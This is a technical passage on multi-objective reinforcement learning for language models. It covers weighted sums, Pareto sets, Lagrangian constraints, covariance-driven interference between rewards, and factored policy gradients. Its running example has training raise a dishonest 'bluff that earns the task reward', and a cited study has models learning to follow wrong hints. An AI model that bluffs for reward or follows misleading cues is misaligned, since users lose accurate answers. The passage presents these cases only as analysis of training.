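Multiplying a single reward by a positive number does not change its best policies when there is no KL penalty. It also leaves the Pareto set unchanged, but it can change which member of that set a weighted sum selects. In the earlier table, policies A and B have task and honesty returns of (0.80, 0.60) and (0.70, 0.90). With equal weights, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.80. If the developer multiplies the task reward by 4, A scores 1.90 and B scores 1.85, so A becomes the best policy. Multiplying a reward by 4 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 4, so "equal weights" means little unless the scale of each reward is also given.

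Rewards inferred from human judgements can be ambiguous in another way. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) models a judge who compares two results and may call them incomparable because each is better in some respect. The probability of each verdict depends only on the sum and standard deviation of the differences between the results. With three rewards, differences of (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and standard deviation, so each verdict has the same probability in both cases. In the first case, however, one result dominates the other, while the second is a trade-off. Two sets of learned rewards can therefore fit the judgements equally well but have different Pareto sets.

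Adding a constant to one reward's return doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks policies, because every policy's total changes by the same amount. It can change the ranking when the developer combines returns with a non-linear *utility function*, such as the minimum, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls worst-case scalarization. For example, a policy with returns (3, 3) has a minimum of 3, so it ranks above one with returns (1, 4), whose minimum is 1. If we add 3 to the first return of both policies, they become (6, 3) and (4, 4), and the second policy ranks higher because its minimum is now 4.

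A potential of −3 at the start of the episode would cause this reversal. Neither policy dominates the other before or after shaping, so Mannion and colleagues' theorem still holds, but the developer ends up with a different member of the Pareto set. To avoid this, the developer can apply the utility function to the unshaped returns and add shaping only to the resulting number.

### What a weighted sum can reach

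Policy D in the earlier table was in the Pareto set, but no weighting selected it, and a random mixture of A and B dominated it. The same is true of the third policy when three policies have returns of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the first reward has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the policies score w, 1 − w and 0.4, and at least one of the first two scores is always 0.5 or more. Using the first two policies half the time each gives average returns of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.4, 0.4). If the third policy had returns of (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

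The eight missing policies in Deep Sea Treasure have the same weakness. For example, the treasure worth 50 takes 14 moves to reach. Going to the furthest treasure in 13 of every 18 episodes and to the nearest in the other five also averages 14 moves, but the average treasure value is about 90.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when policies can be random, the achievable long-run average costs fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Each corner belongs to a policy without randomness. Weighted sums can then find every Pareto-optimal policy, but *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) points out that the choice of weights still matters. Strictly positive weights rule out policies that another policy dominates, but if a weight is zero, the sum may return one. For instance, with no weight on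 honesty, returns of (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.5) tie, even though the second is better on honesty.

However, a policy found in this sense may only tie for best under some weighting. In the example with three policies, equal weights give 0.5 to (1, 0), to (0, 1) and to every mixture of the two. A training algorithm could return any of them, and any slight change in the weights makes one extreme the only best policy. A non-linear utility function can determine the proportions of the mixture. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front* considers utilities that always improve when one average improves and the others stay the same. It proves that the best policy is then a mixture of at most as many non-random policies as there are rewards, so two are enough for a task reward and an honesty reward.

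Trade-offs between rewards and the choice of weights don't matter if some policy is best on every reward, because every positive weighting then selects such a policy. Some rewards for stated confidence are designed to share an optimum with the reward for correctness.

### Constraints and multipliers

Instead of choosing weights, a developer can ask for the best task return among policies whose honesty return is at least c. The usual way to solve this is to maximise the *Lagrangian*

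$$V_T(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(V_H(\pi)-c\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where V_T and V_H are the task and honesty returns. For a fixed multiplier λ, the term −λc is the same for all policies, so this is a weighted sum in which the task has weight 1 and honesty has weight λ. The difference is that the algorithm adjusts λ during training, raising it when honesty falls short of c and lowering it when honesty exceeds c.

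Suppose that only policies A and B are available and that c is 0.75. Using each half the time gives an honesty return of exactly 0.75 and a task return of 0.75, which is the highest task return that meets the requirement. A maximises the Lagrangian when λ is below 1/3, and B does when λ is above 1/3. Suppose also that λ starts at 0.30 and that each update changes it by 0.2 times the shortfall or excess in honesty return. A's shortfall of 0.15 raises λ to 0.33 and then to 0.36. B now maximises the Lagrangian, and its excess of 0.15 lowers λ back to 0.33. The two policies then keep alternating, so the requirement holds on average. But if the developer stops training and keeps the latest policy, it will be either A, which is not honest enough, or B, which gives up more task quality than necessary.

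*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen in very simple problems. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two allowed moves with equal probability achieves this, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

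The agent cannot learn to do so from any fixed weights. Let each step at the base earn 1 and each step in a region earn that region's multiplier. If both multipliers are 0.9, the best policies have the agent return to the base on every second step, which leaves too little time for the regions. If both are 1.1, the best policies have it settle in one region and never leave. The desired policy is among the best only when both are exactly 1, but then every policy earns 1 per step, so the agent has no reason to prefer the desired one.

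Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by giving the current multipliers to the policy as an input and continuing to update them after training. They prove that the agent then meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that its average main reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where η is the step size of the multiplier updates and B is the largest possible gap between a single reward and its requirement. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy exceeds every requirement by a positive margin.

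A constraint on an average can also be met while the model fails in particular situations. If 80% of questions are everyday ones with an honesty return of 1 and 20% are medical ones with a return of 0.5, the average is still 0.9. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that constraints on the total over an episode do not guarantee safety in every state, and that a single multiplier applies the same penalty everywhere. A developer who needs a minimum level of honesty on medical questions has to constrain it separately.

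### Averages over episodes and results within each one

Mixing policies improves average returns, but sometimes each episode has to turn out well. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a robot taxi that serves two neighbourhoods and has three time steps left before it must recharge. It can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood, two in the second, or one in each, for returns of (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). No weighted sum of the two returns is highest for the balanced option. Choosing the first option on 40% of days and the second on 60% gives an average of (1.2, 1.2), which is higher than (1, 1), but every day one neighbourhood gets no rides.

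Whether the mixture is better depends on when the utility function u is applied to the vector of returns R:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[R]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(R)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the utility of the expected return, and the right-hand side is the expected utility of the return. If u is the minimum, the mixture scores 1.2 on the left and 0 on the right, while the balanced option scores 1 on both. Similarly, a model could answer half its questions correctly but make false claims about its certainty, and answer the other half wrongly but make true claims about its certainty. It would average 0.5 on each reward, though no answer would be both correct and honest.

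With expected utility, the best action can depend on the rewards an agent has already received. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a utility equal to the product of two returns. Suppose the agent can choose between future returns of (1, 1) and (10, 0). If it has earned nothing so far, the first is better, because the products are 1 and 0. If it has already earned (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), so the second is better, because the products are 11 and 100. Their algorithm therefore computes values from the current state, the rewards so far and the time remaining. It rounds the accumulated rewards to points on a grid to keep the number of cases manageable.

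*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) points out that such a policy still needs reward information after training has ended, unlike an ordinary policy for a single reward. In the paper's example, the agent's first step earns (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and both outcomes lead to the same state. The agent then chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and its utility is the smaller of the two totals. An agent that knows its first reward can always pick the other one and get a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the current state picks wrongly half the time, so its average utility is 2. Needing rewards after deployment may be a problem for a robot whose rewards came from laboratory sensors, for example.

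Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. The developer should also use these predictions while training the policy. In the example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), which does not help the agent choose. If another route had guaranteed returns of (3, 3), the agent would do better to take it, with a utility of 3 rather than 2, but a policy trained on the true rewards would not.

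However, the agent does not need a record of past rewards if it always arrives in a given state with the same accumulated rewards, or if all rewards come at the end of the episode. A language model that gets all its rewards for a complete answer meets the second condition, but a model that receives rewards at each of many turns may not.

### Shaping a rare reward alongside frequent ones

When one reward arrives at every step and another only at the end of an episode, the frequent one can dominate learning even if the developer cares equally about both. In *PRISM*, van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this by training simulated robots on several rewards and withholding one until the end of each episode. The delay reduced the hypervolume by 20% to 40%, mainly because the programs no longer found policies that did well on the withheld reward.

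PRISM trains a network to predict each step's share of the withheld total from the state, the action and the frequent rewards. The network is trained so that its predictions for an episode add up to the observed total. PRISM also penalises policies that respond differently to mirror-image situations, since the robots' bodies are largely symmetrical. The table shows the average hypervolume over ten trials.

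| Robot | One reward withheld | PRISM | All rewards at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 0.84 | 1.58 | 1.30 |
| Walker (×10⁴) | 3.34 | 4.77 | 4.21 |
| Half-cheetah (×10⁴) | 0.97 | 2.25 | 1.70 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 1.09 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

PRISM compensated for the missing information in all four cases. It also outperformed programs that received every reward at every step, but those programs trained without the symmetry penalty, and removing the penalty from PRISM made its results worse. Its lead therefore does not mean that predicted rewards are better than true ones.

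van der Knaap and colleagues argue that shaping several rewards separately can distort the Pareto front. That is true of arbitrary bonuses, but Mannion and colleagues' theorem rules it out for potentials that end at zero. PRISM's own predictions are not potential differences. If they added up exactly to the withheld total in every episode, they would leave every policy's undiscounted return unchanged, and so also the Pareto set. In practice the network only approximates the total, and with discounting it also matters how early in the episode the predicted rewards arrive.

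The theory that inspired the network's design does not close this gap. It concerns a shaping reward called *scaled opportunity value*, which adds

$$k\big(\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big)+(k-1)R$$

to the original reward R, where V is the value of a state under the best policy and k is a positive number. The total is kR plus a potential difference. With one reward, this leaves the best policy unchanged. With several, it also multiplies the weight of the shaped reward by k, and k = 4 on the task reward is enough to change the choice from policy B to policy A.

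## When raising one reward raises or lowers another: the covariance condition

Training on a weighted sum of two rewards can lower one of them for a while, even when the policy that maximizes the sum does well on both. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this *cross-objective interference* and derive a condition for it that depends on how the rewards vary together across the model's current answers.

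### The covariance law

Suppose a trainer gives each answer y a combined score s(y). An idealised training step replaces the current policy π with the policy π⁺ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[s]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^+\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the KL-penalised objective from earlier, with the current policy as the reference model and 1/η in place of β. A small η means a small step. The solution again multiplies each probability by an exponential:

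$$\pi^+(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\eta s}]}\approx\pi(y)\big[1+\eta\,(s(y)-\bar s)\big],$$

where s̄ is the mean score under π. Answers that score above the mean become more likely, and the others become less likely. Multiplying both sides by any reward r and adding up over the answers gives the law:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r,s)+O(\eta^2).$$

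The covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive if answers with a high score tend to earn a high reward r. With many prompts, the change is the average of the covariances within each prompt.

If r is the score itself, the covariance is the variance of s, which is never negative, so a small step cannot lower the combined score to first order. It can lower one of the rewards in it. Let T and H be the task and honesty rewards and let s = w_T T + w_H H. Then

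$$\mathrm{Cov}(H,s)=w_H\,\mathrm{Var}(H)+w_T\,\mathrm{Cov}(T,H).$$

The variance of the honesty reward always pushes honesty up, while the task reward pushes it up or down depending on the sign of Cov(T,H). If that covariance is zero, the task reward has no first-order effect on honesty, whatever its weight. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for rewards scaled to have a variance of 1, where the correlation replaces Cov(T,H).

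A trainer can make the covariance zero by using the second reward only where the first is constant. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) adds an exploration bonus only in groups of rollouts where the task reward does not vary. Groups with both successful and failed rollouts keep their original advantages. The guarantee covers only a single update from given parameters, because later updates use different rollouts.

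### One prompt with three replies

Suppose a model gives three replies to a question:

| Reply | Probability | Task reward | Honesty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and honest | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bluff that earns the task reward | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest admission of ignorance | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The mean task reward is 0.6 and the mean honesty reward is 0.7. Only the first reply earns 1 on both rewards, so Cov(T,H) = 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.7 = −0.12. The variance of honesty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A small step therefore changes the honesty return by η(0.21 w_H − 0.12 w_T), which is negative if w_H is less than about 0.57 w_T, even though the first reply is the best on both rewards.

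With a task weight of 1 and an honesty weight of 0.25, the scores are 1.25, 1 and 0.25. The mean is 0.775, so the bluff is above average and the admission of ignorance is well below. Training moves probability from the admission to the other two replies. The average honesty reward falls because the admission loses more probability than the first reply gains.

The value 0.57 is the admission's share of honest replies, 0.4/0.7. This share falls as the first reply displaces the admission, so the same weights can lower honesty early in training and raise it later. The table shows the idealised update for weights 1 and 0.25, with the step sizes η summed over training.

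| Total step size | Correct and honest | Bluff | Admission | Honesty return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1.39 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

At time 1.39, the admission's share of honest replies has fallen to 0.25, which equals the relative weight of honesty, and honesty rises from then on. A developer who stopped there would conclude that the task reward damages honesty, but would see no harm if they looked only at the end.

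The model might also give a fourth kind of reply, a wrong answer with a false claim of certainty, which earns neither reward. If a, b, c and d are the probabilities of the four replies in that order, then Cov(T,H) = ad − bc. For example, if the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the covariance is +0.08, and training on the task reward alone would raise honesty. Whether two rewards conflict in this sense depends on the model's current answers as well as on the rewards. The same is true of the claimed conflict between accuracy and calibration.

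The relevant covariance is the average of the covariances within each prompt. Suppose half the prompts are like the one with three replies, and on the other half the model always gives a wrong answer with false certainty. The average covariance within prompts is −0.06. Pooling all the answers instead gives +0.045, because both rewards are higher on the first half of the prompts. Training on a given question cannot exploit this difference between easy and hard questions.

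### An exact version for steps of any size

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a related equation without assuming a small step or a particular training method. Let ω(y) = π⁺(y)/π(y) be the factor by which an update changes the probability of answer y. If the new policy gives only answers that were already possible, ω has a mean of 1 under the old policy, and

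$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\omega,r).$$

This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average. For the idealised small step, ω is about 1 + η(s − s̄), which gives Lu and Jiang's law. The exact version requires the policy after the update, so it can only account for a change that has already happened.

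The quantity r does not have to be part of the score. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt contained a hint that named one of the options, and the hint was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Agreeing with the hint had covaried with being correct, so training increased agreement even though agreement itself was not rewarded. The changes that Soubki and colleagues estimated from the covariance closely matched those they measured directly.

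### The Fisher metric

One can also ask whether the gradients of the two returns are perpendicular, but the answer depends on how one measures angles between parameter changes. With the ordinary inner product, rewriting the same policy in terms of different parameters can change the angle. The *Fisher information matrix* avoids this by measuring a parameter change by its effect on the policy:

$$F=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)^{\top}\big].$$

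For a small parameter change d, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about ½ dᵀFd. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses this approximation to define the metric. The *natural policy gradient*, F⁻¹∇J, is the direction that raises a return J fastest for a given divergence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits it to Kakade (2001) and notes that it does not depend on how the policy is parameterized.

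Now take an unrestricted policy, which has a separate adjustable number, or *logit*, for every possible answer. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. If π is the vector of probabilities, then F = diag(π) − ππᵀ, as *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) derives. Let T and H also stand for the vectors that list each answer's rewards. Their gradients are g_T = FT and g_H = FH, and their inner product under the Fisher metric is

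$$g_T^{\top}F^{\dagger}g_H=T^{\top}F F^{\dagger}F H=T^{\top}FH=\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(T,H).$$

F† denotes the pseudoinverse of F, which has no ordinary inverse because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For an unrestricted policy, the gradients of two rewards are perpendicular under the Fisher metric exactly when the rewards have zero covariance. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that a natural gradient step on such a policy has the form of soft policy iteration, which for a single prompt is the same exponential reweighting as in the covariance law.

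### Ordinary gradient steps and neural networks

Ordinary gradient steps behave differently from natural gradient steps, even for an unrestricted policy. The ordinary gradient changes the logit of answer y in proportion to π(y)(s(y) − s̄), so the logits of common answers change more than those of rare answers with the same score. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) calls the result a "warped" version of the natural gradient's dynamics.

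In the example with three replies, the ordinary inner product of the two gradients is −0.0432, and the squared length of the honesty gradient is 0.0666. A small ordinary gradient step therefore lowers honesty if the honesty weight is below about 0.65 of the task weight, compared with 0.57 for the natural gradient. With a relative weight of 0.6, a small natural gradient step would raise honesty and a small ordinary one would lower it.

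Zero covariance does not rule out interference either. Suppose a model is correct 80% of the time and honest 30% of the time, and the two are independent. The covariance is zero, but the ordinary inner product of the gradients is about −0.008, so a step on the task reward slightly lowers honesty. This happens because the step adds the most probability to the most common reply, which is correct but dishonest.

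A neural network does not have a separate parameter for each answer. According to *Advanced Policies* (2020), the natural gradient is then the parameter change whose effect on the log-probabilities is closest to the desired one in weighted least squares. The Fisher inner product becomes the covariance between approximations of the two rewards, each consisting of the part that the network can follow by changing its parameters.

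These parts can have a covariance of the opposite sign. Suppose the only adjustable parameter in the three-reply example is the logit of the correct and honest reply, so the other two replies keep their relative proportions. Raising this parameter increases the task return at a rate of 0.12 and the honesty return at a rate of 0.09. Both gradients point in the same direction, although the rewards still have a covariance of −0.12. Networks also share parameters between prompts, so a step that raises honesty on one question can lower it on another. The covariance law does not account for this because it treats each prompt separately.

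Developers rarely use exact natural gradients for large networks, since the Fisher matrix has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes a compromise, which is to take the natural gradient with respect to the logits and then backpropagate it through the network as usual.

GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. This cannot reverse the sign of the covariance for a single prompt, but it changes how much each prompt counts in the average, so it can reverse the sign of the average. GRPO also clips updates, so some tokens contribute nothing to the gradient. Lu and Jiang prove that a small enough natural gradient step still does not lower a reward if the clipped part is small compared with how much the reward would have risen without clipping.

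### Nine ways of combining three rewards

Lu and Jiang also trained language models on several rewards at once. Most of their tests used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with three rewards that were each 0 or 1. A response earned the *accuracy* reward if its final answer was right, the *clarity* reward if it marked its answer and showed its steps, and the *conciseness* reward if it was shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

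Lu and Jiang compared their own method, COVER, with nine existing ones. Five of the nine adjust or combine the rewards: fixed equal weights, two kinds of changing weights, Lagrangian multipliers, and a rule that favours rewards lagging behind their best values. Three others compute a separate gradient for each reward and choose how to combine them. One of these uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. The ninth, FAMO, takes a single gradient of a combined loss and adjusts the weights according to how much each reward's own loss changed after the update. Lu and Jiang counted a run as interference if one reward fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range, while another reward improved after that peak.

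By this definition, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. Eighteen of these were among the 20 runs with two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only fixed equal weights caused interference. Switching to GRPO hardly changed this pattern. Results also varied among larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base.

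Accuracy can also fall because training is unstable, so Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

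Most of the fall therefore came from combining the rewards. This conciseness reward probably contributed a good deal because it has no fixed target. As responses get shorter, the average length they are compared with also falls, so the reward keeps favoring even shorter ones. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, programs also shrank, from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. A reward with a fixed length limit might have interfered less.

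Lu and Jiang also found that the cosines of the angles between the three rewards' gradients were mostly non-negative and approached zero during training. Methods that remove conflicting parts of gradients would therefore have had little to remove in these runs, even though accuracy fell.

### How well the covariance predicted declines

The covariance law's clearest success was on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. One of the three rewards was called helpfulness but measured length, up to 150 words. With equal weights, this reward's covariance with the combined score was close to zero on average and negative for about 42% of training prompts, far more than for the other rewards. The length reward ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction following gained 0.19.

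The size of the covariance also reflected how quickly accuracy was improving. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps and then levelled off. Its average covariance with the score was 0.057 during the rise and about 0.009 afterwards.

But the law did not predict the main effect in the study. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 0.50 to 0.36, although accuracy covaried negatively with the score on almost none of the training prompts. The law also did not predict the fall in the MBPP pass rate. On XSum, a news summarisation task, summaries shrank to about four tokens and the reward for covering the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, yet that reward had a negative covariance with the score on only about 2% of prompts.

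Lu and Jiang say the misses occur because the law describes only one update. That can't be the whole explanation, because if each update had raised accuracy on the test questions, accuracy would have risen over the run. By the Price equation, accuracy can fall on a fixed set of questions only if the updates on balance favoured less accurate answers to them. The real updates must therefore have differed from the idealised ones on the test questions. They may have been too large for a first-order approximation, or training on some questions may have changed the answers to others. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

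### Adjusting the weights during training

COVER, short for "covariance-floor enforced reweighting", tries to prevent declines by monitoring the covariances. For each reward it computes the covariance, within each prompt, between the reward and the weight that the answer received in the clipped update. It then averages over prompts and recent steps. If the result c̄ is below a chosen target c\*, COVER raises the logarithm of the reward's weight in proportion to the shortfall:

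$$\log\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\log\lambda+\eta_\lambda\max(0,\;c^*-\bar c).$$

The method never lowers λ directly, but raising one weight reduces the others' shares of the total. It doesn't need a separate gradient for each reward, so it adds little computation. The table shows how the accuracy target affected Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base's results on MATH-500, averaged over three runs. A target of 0 amounts to fixed equal weights.

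| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weight | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The highest target helped most but reduced conciseness somewhat. The covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16 and never reached targets of 0.20 or more, so with those targets COVER raised the weight of accuracy at every step, acting more as a schedule than as a controller. With a target of 0.15, which the covariance could reach, it did no better than equal weights. COVER looks better in Lu and Jiang's comparison of ten methods, with a fall of 0.04 against 0.14 for equal weights, but the comparison shows only one run per method.

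As a control, Lu and Jiang fixed the weights at COVER's own average from the start. On IFEval, instruction following reached 0.676 with the fixed weights and 0.714 with COVER, so the timing of the weight changes may matter. However, the fixed weights did better on helpfulness, with 0.764 against 0.729.

On MBPP, COVER reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, and conciseness ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864. On GSM8K, where accuracy and clarity improved together under equal weights, accuracy was 0.830 with COVER and 0.848 without it, and conciseness was slightly higher. COVER did not stop the collapse on XSum, where the reward lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, before the weights had changed much. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the fall in accuracy and kept accuracy above the result for equal weights, so the best setting for a small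 model may not suit a larger one.

An alternative is to remove the correlations between the rewards before adding them, but Olaleye and colleagues show that if two rewards are strongly positively correlated and have unequal weights, this can make the smaller weight negative. In one of their mathematics experiments, a reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

### Why models differ

The covariance law does not explain why the same rewards caused so much more interference in Qwen2.5 than in Qwen3. Lu and Jiang propose that training on the combined score can stall at a poor solution that favours the easier rewards, and that some models are more prone to this than others. Their analysis uses the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*. If V(θ) is the expected combined score and V\* its highest possible value, the condition is

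$$\tfrac12\|\nabla V(\theta)\|^2\ge\mu\,\big(V^*-V(\theta)\big),\qquad \mu>0.$$

When it holds, the gradient cannot vanish while the policy is still far from the best one. Lu and Jiang derive the inequality with

$$\mu=\frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,s^*\gamma-2B\sigma_{\max}\right),$$

where p\* is the probability of the best answer, s\* is its score and B is an upper limit on the size of any score. The number σ_max measures how strongly the network's parameters can affect its logits. The factor γ is larger when the gradients of an answer's tokens point in similar directions and when even the weakest effect on the logits, σ_min, is large. On this account, a model should be less likely to stall if it already gives the best answer fairly often and its token gradients reinforce one another.

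However, μ can never be positive under the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that no token has a probability above 1 − ε, so the odds p\*/(1 − p\*) of an answer with L tokens are at most 1/(Lε). By definition, γ is at most √2 σ_min ε√L. Since s\* cannot exceed B, the first term in the bracket is at most √2 Bσ_min/√L, which is always smaller than the 2Bσ_max subtracted from it. When μ is negative, the inequality holds for every model, because its left side is a square and its right side is never positive. It therefore cannot be used to tell which models stall.

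The proof also assumes a single best answer, but with rewards of 0 or 1, many answers can share the top score. Lu and Jiang did not measure the quantities in the formula for either family of models, because some require too much computation, and they present the analysis mainly as an explanatory framework. They also tried an approximate remedy that pushes the token gradients towards a shared direction, but it did not bring the improvement they had hoped for.

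A simpler hypothesis, based on response lengths, is that models may lose accuracy once their responses become too short for the necessary reasoning, and that Qwen3 models may usually stop shortening before that point. Qwen3-8B-Base shortened its responses from about 1,900 tokens to about 650 and became more accurate, while the other large models in the study ended at about 100 tokens. With equal weights, Qwen3-1.7B-Base also lost accuracy as its responses shrank to about 210 tokens. A direct test would hold response length fixed while varying the model.

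## Crediting each reward to the part of the output it judges

When GRPO trains a model on the sum of two rewards, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Suppose a model gives a correct answer and then makes a false statement about how it found it. The task reward makes both the answer and the statement more likely, although the reward is only for the answer. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats this as noise, because each token's update includes the credit for all the other tokens, and that credit can vary far more than the token's own contribution.

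A trainer can instead credit each reward only to the words it judges. This either removes noise or changes what the model learns, depending on which reward the trainer drops from which words.

### Influence networks

In *Factored Policy Gradients*, Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh (2021) study actions with many parts, such as the settings of all the traffic lights in a district. They assume that, in a given state, the policy chooses the parts a₁, …, aₙ independently. Let zᵢ be the score of part i, r_j one of the rewards and λ_j its weight. The ordinary policy gradient multiplies every zᵢ by the whole weighted sum of rewards, Σ_j λ_j r_j.

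An *influence network* is a diagram with the parts of the action on one side, the rewards on the other, and a line from each part to every reward it can affect. Let K_ij be 1 if there is a line from part i to reward j, and 0 otherwise. The factored policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i z_i\sum_j K_{ij}\,\lambda_j\,r_j\Big].$$

Each part's score now multiplies only the rewards that part can affect. Spooner and colleagues call the sum of the omitted rewards the part's *factor baseline*.

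To see why the omission is harmless, take a reward r_j that does not depend on part i. The other parts determine r_j, and the policy chooses part i independently of them, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_j\,z_i\,|\,s]=\mathbb{E}[r_j\,|\,s]\;\mathbb{E}[z_i\,|\,s]=0.$$

The last step holds because a score averages to zero. The proof allows the parts to share parameters. In episodes with several steps, r_j stands for everything that follows, so the network needs a line between a part and a reward if the part can affect that reward at any later time.

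Suppose a controller turns a heater on half the time and, independently, a lamp on half the time. It earns 1 if the heater is on and 10 if the lamp is on. The score for the heater's log-odds is 0.5 when the heater is on and −0.5 when it is off. With both rewards, the four equally likely outcomes (both on, only the heater on, only the lamp on, both off) contribute 5.5, 0.5, −5 and 0 to the heater's update. With the heater's reward alone, they contribute 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Both averages are 0.25, but including the lamp's reward makes the update from each sample far noisier.

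Dropping a reward can occasionally increase the noise. If the heater's reward is 11 when it is on and 10 when it is off, and the other reward is always −10, the total is 1 or 0 and the gradient samples are 0.5 and 0. Without the −10, the samples are 5.5 and −5. Spooner and colleagues prove that if every reward has a lower limit, adding suitable constants to the rewards prevents this increase.

### A thousand numbers and nine traffic lights

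In the simplest test in *Factored Policy Gradients*, a program must find a hidden list of 1,000 numbers. It proposes a list and is penalized by the sum of the distances between the proposed and hidden numbers. The ordinary gradient scores each proposed number by this sum, while the factored gradient scores it by its own distance. Over ten runs, the program learned faster and settled more steadily with the factored gradient. Without a baseline, the ordinary gradient was stable only with a step size of 0.001, compared with 0.5 for the other methods.

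A learned baseline that took the other numbers into account also helped the ordinary gradient, but it reduced the speed from about 10,000 updates per second to 80. The factored gradient ran at between 9,670 and 9,950. This task is ideal for the method because the costs are separate and Spooner and colleagues supplied the correct network.

A harder version of the experiment used a penalty that depended on every number except the last. The large shared penalty dominated the ordinary gradient, and its estimates for the last number stayed noisy. The factored gradient avoided this problem by excluding the penalty from the last number's update.

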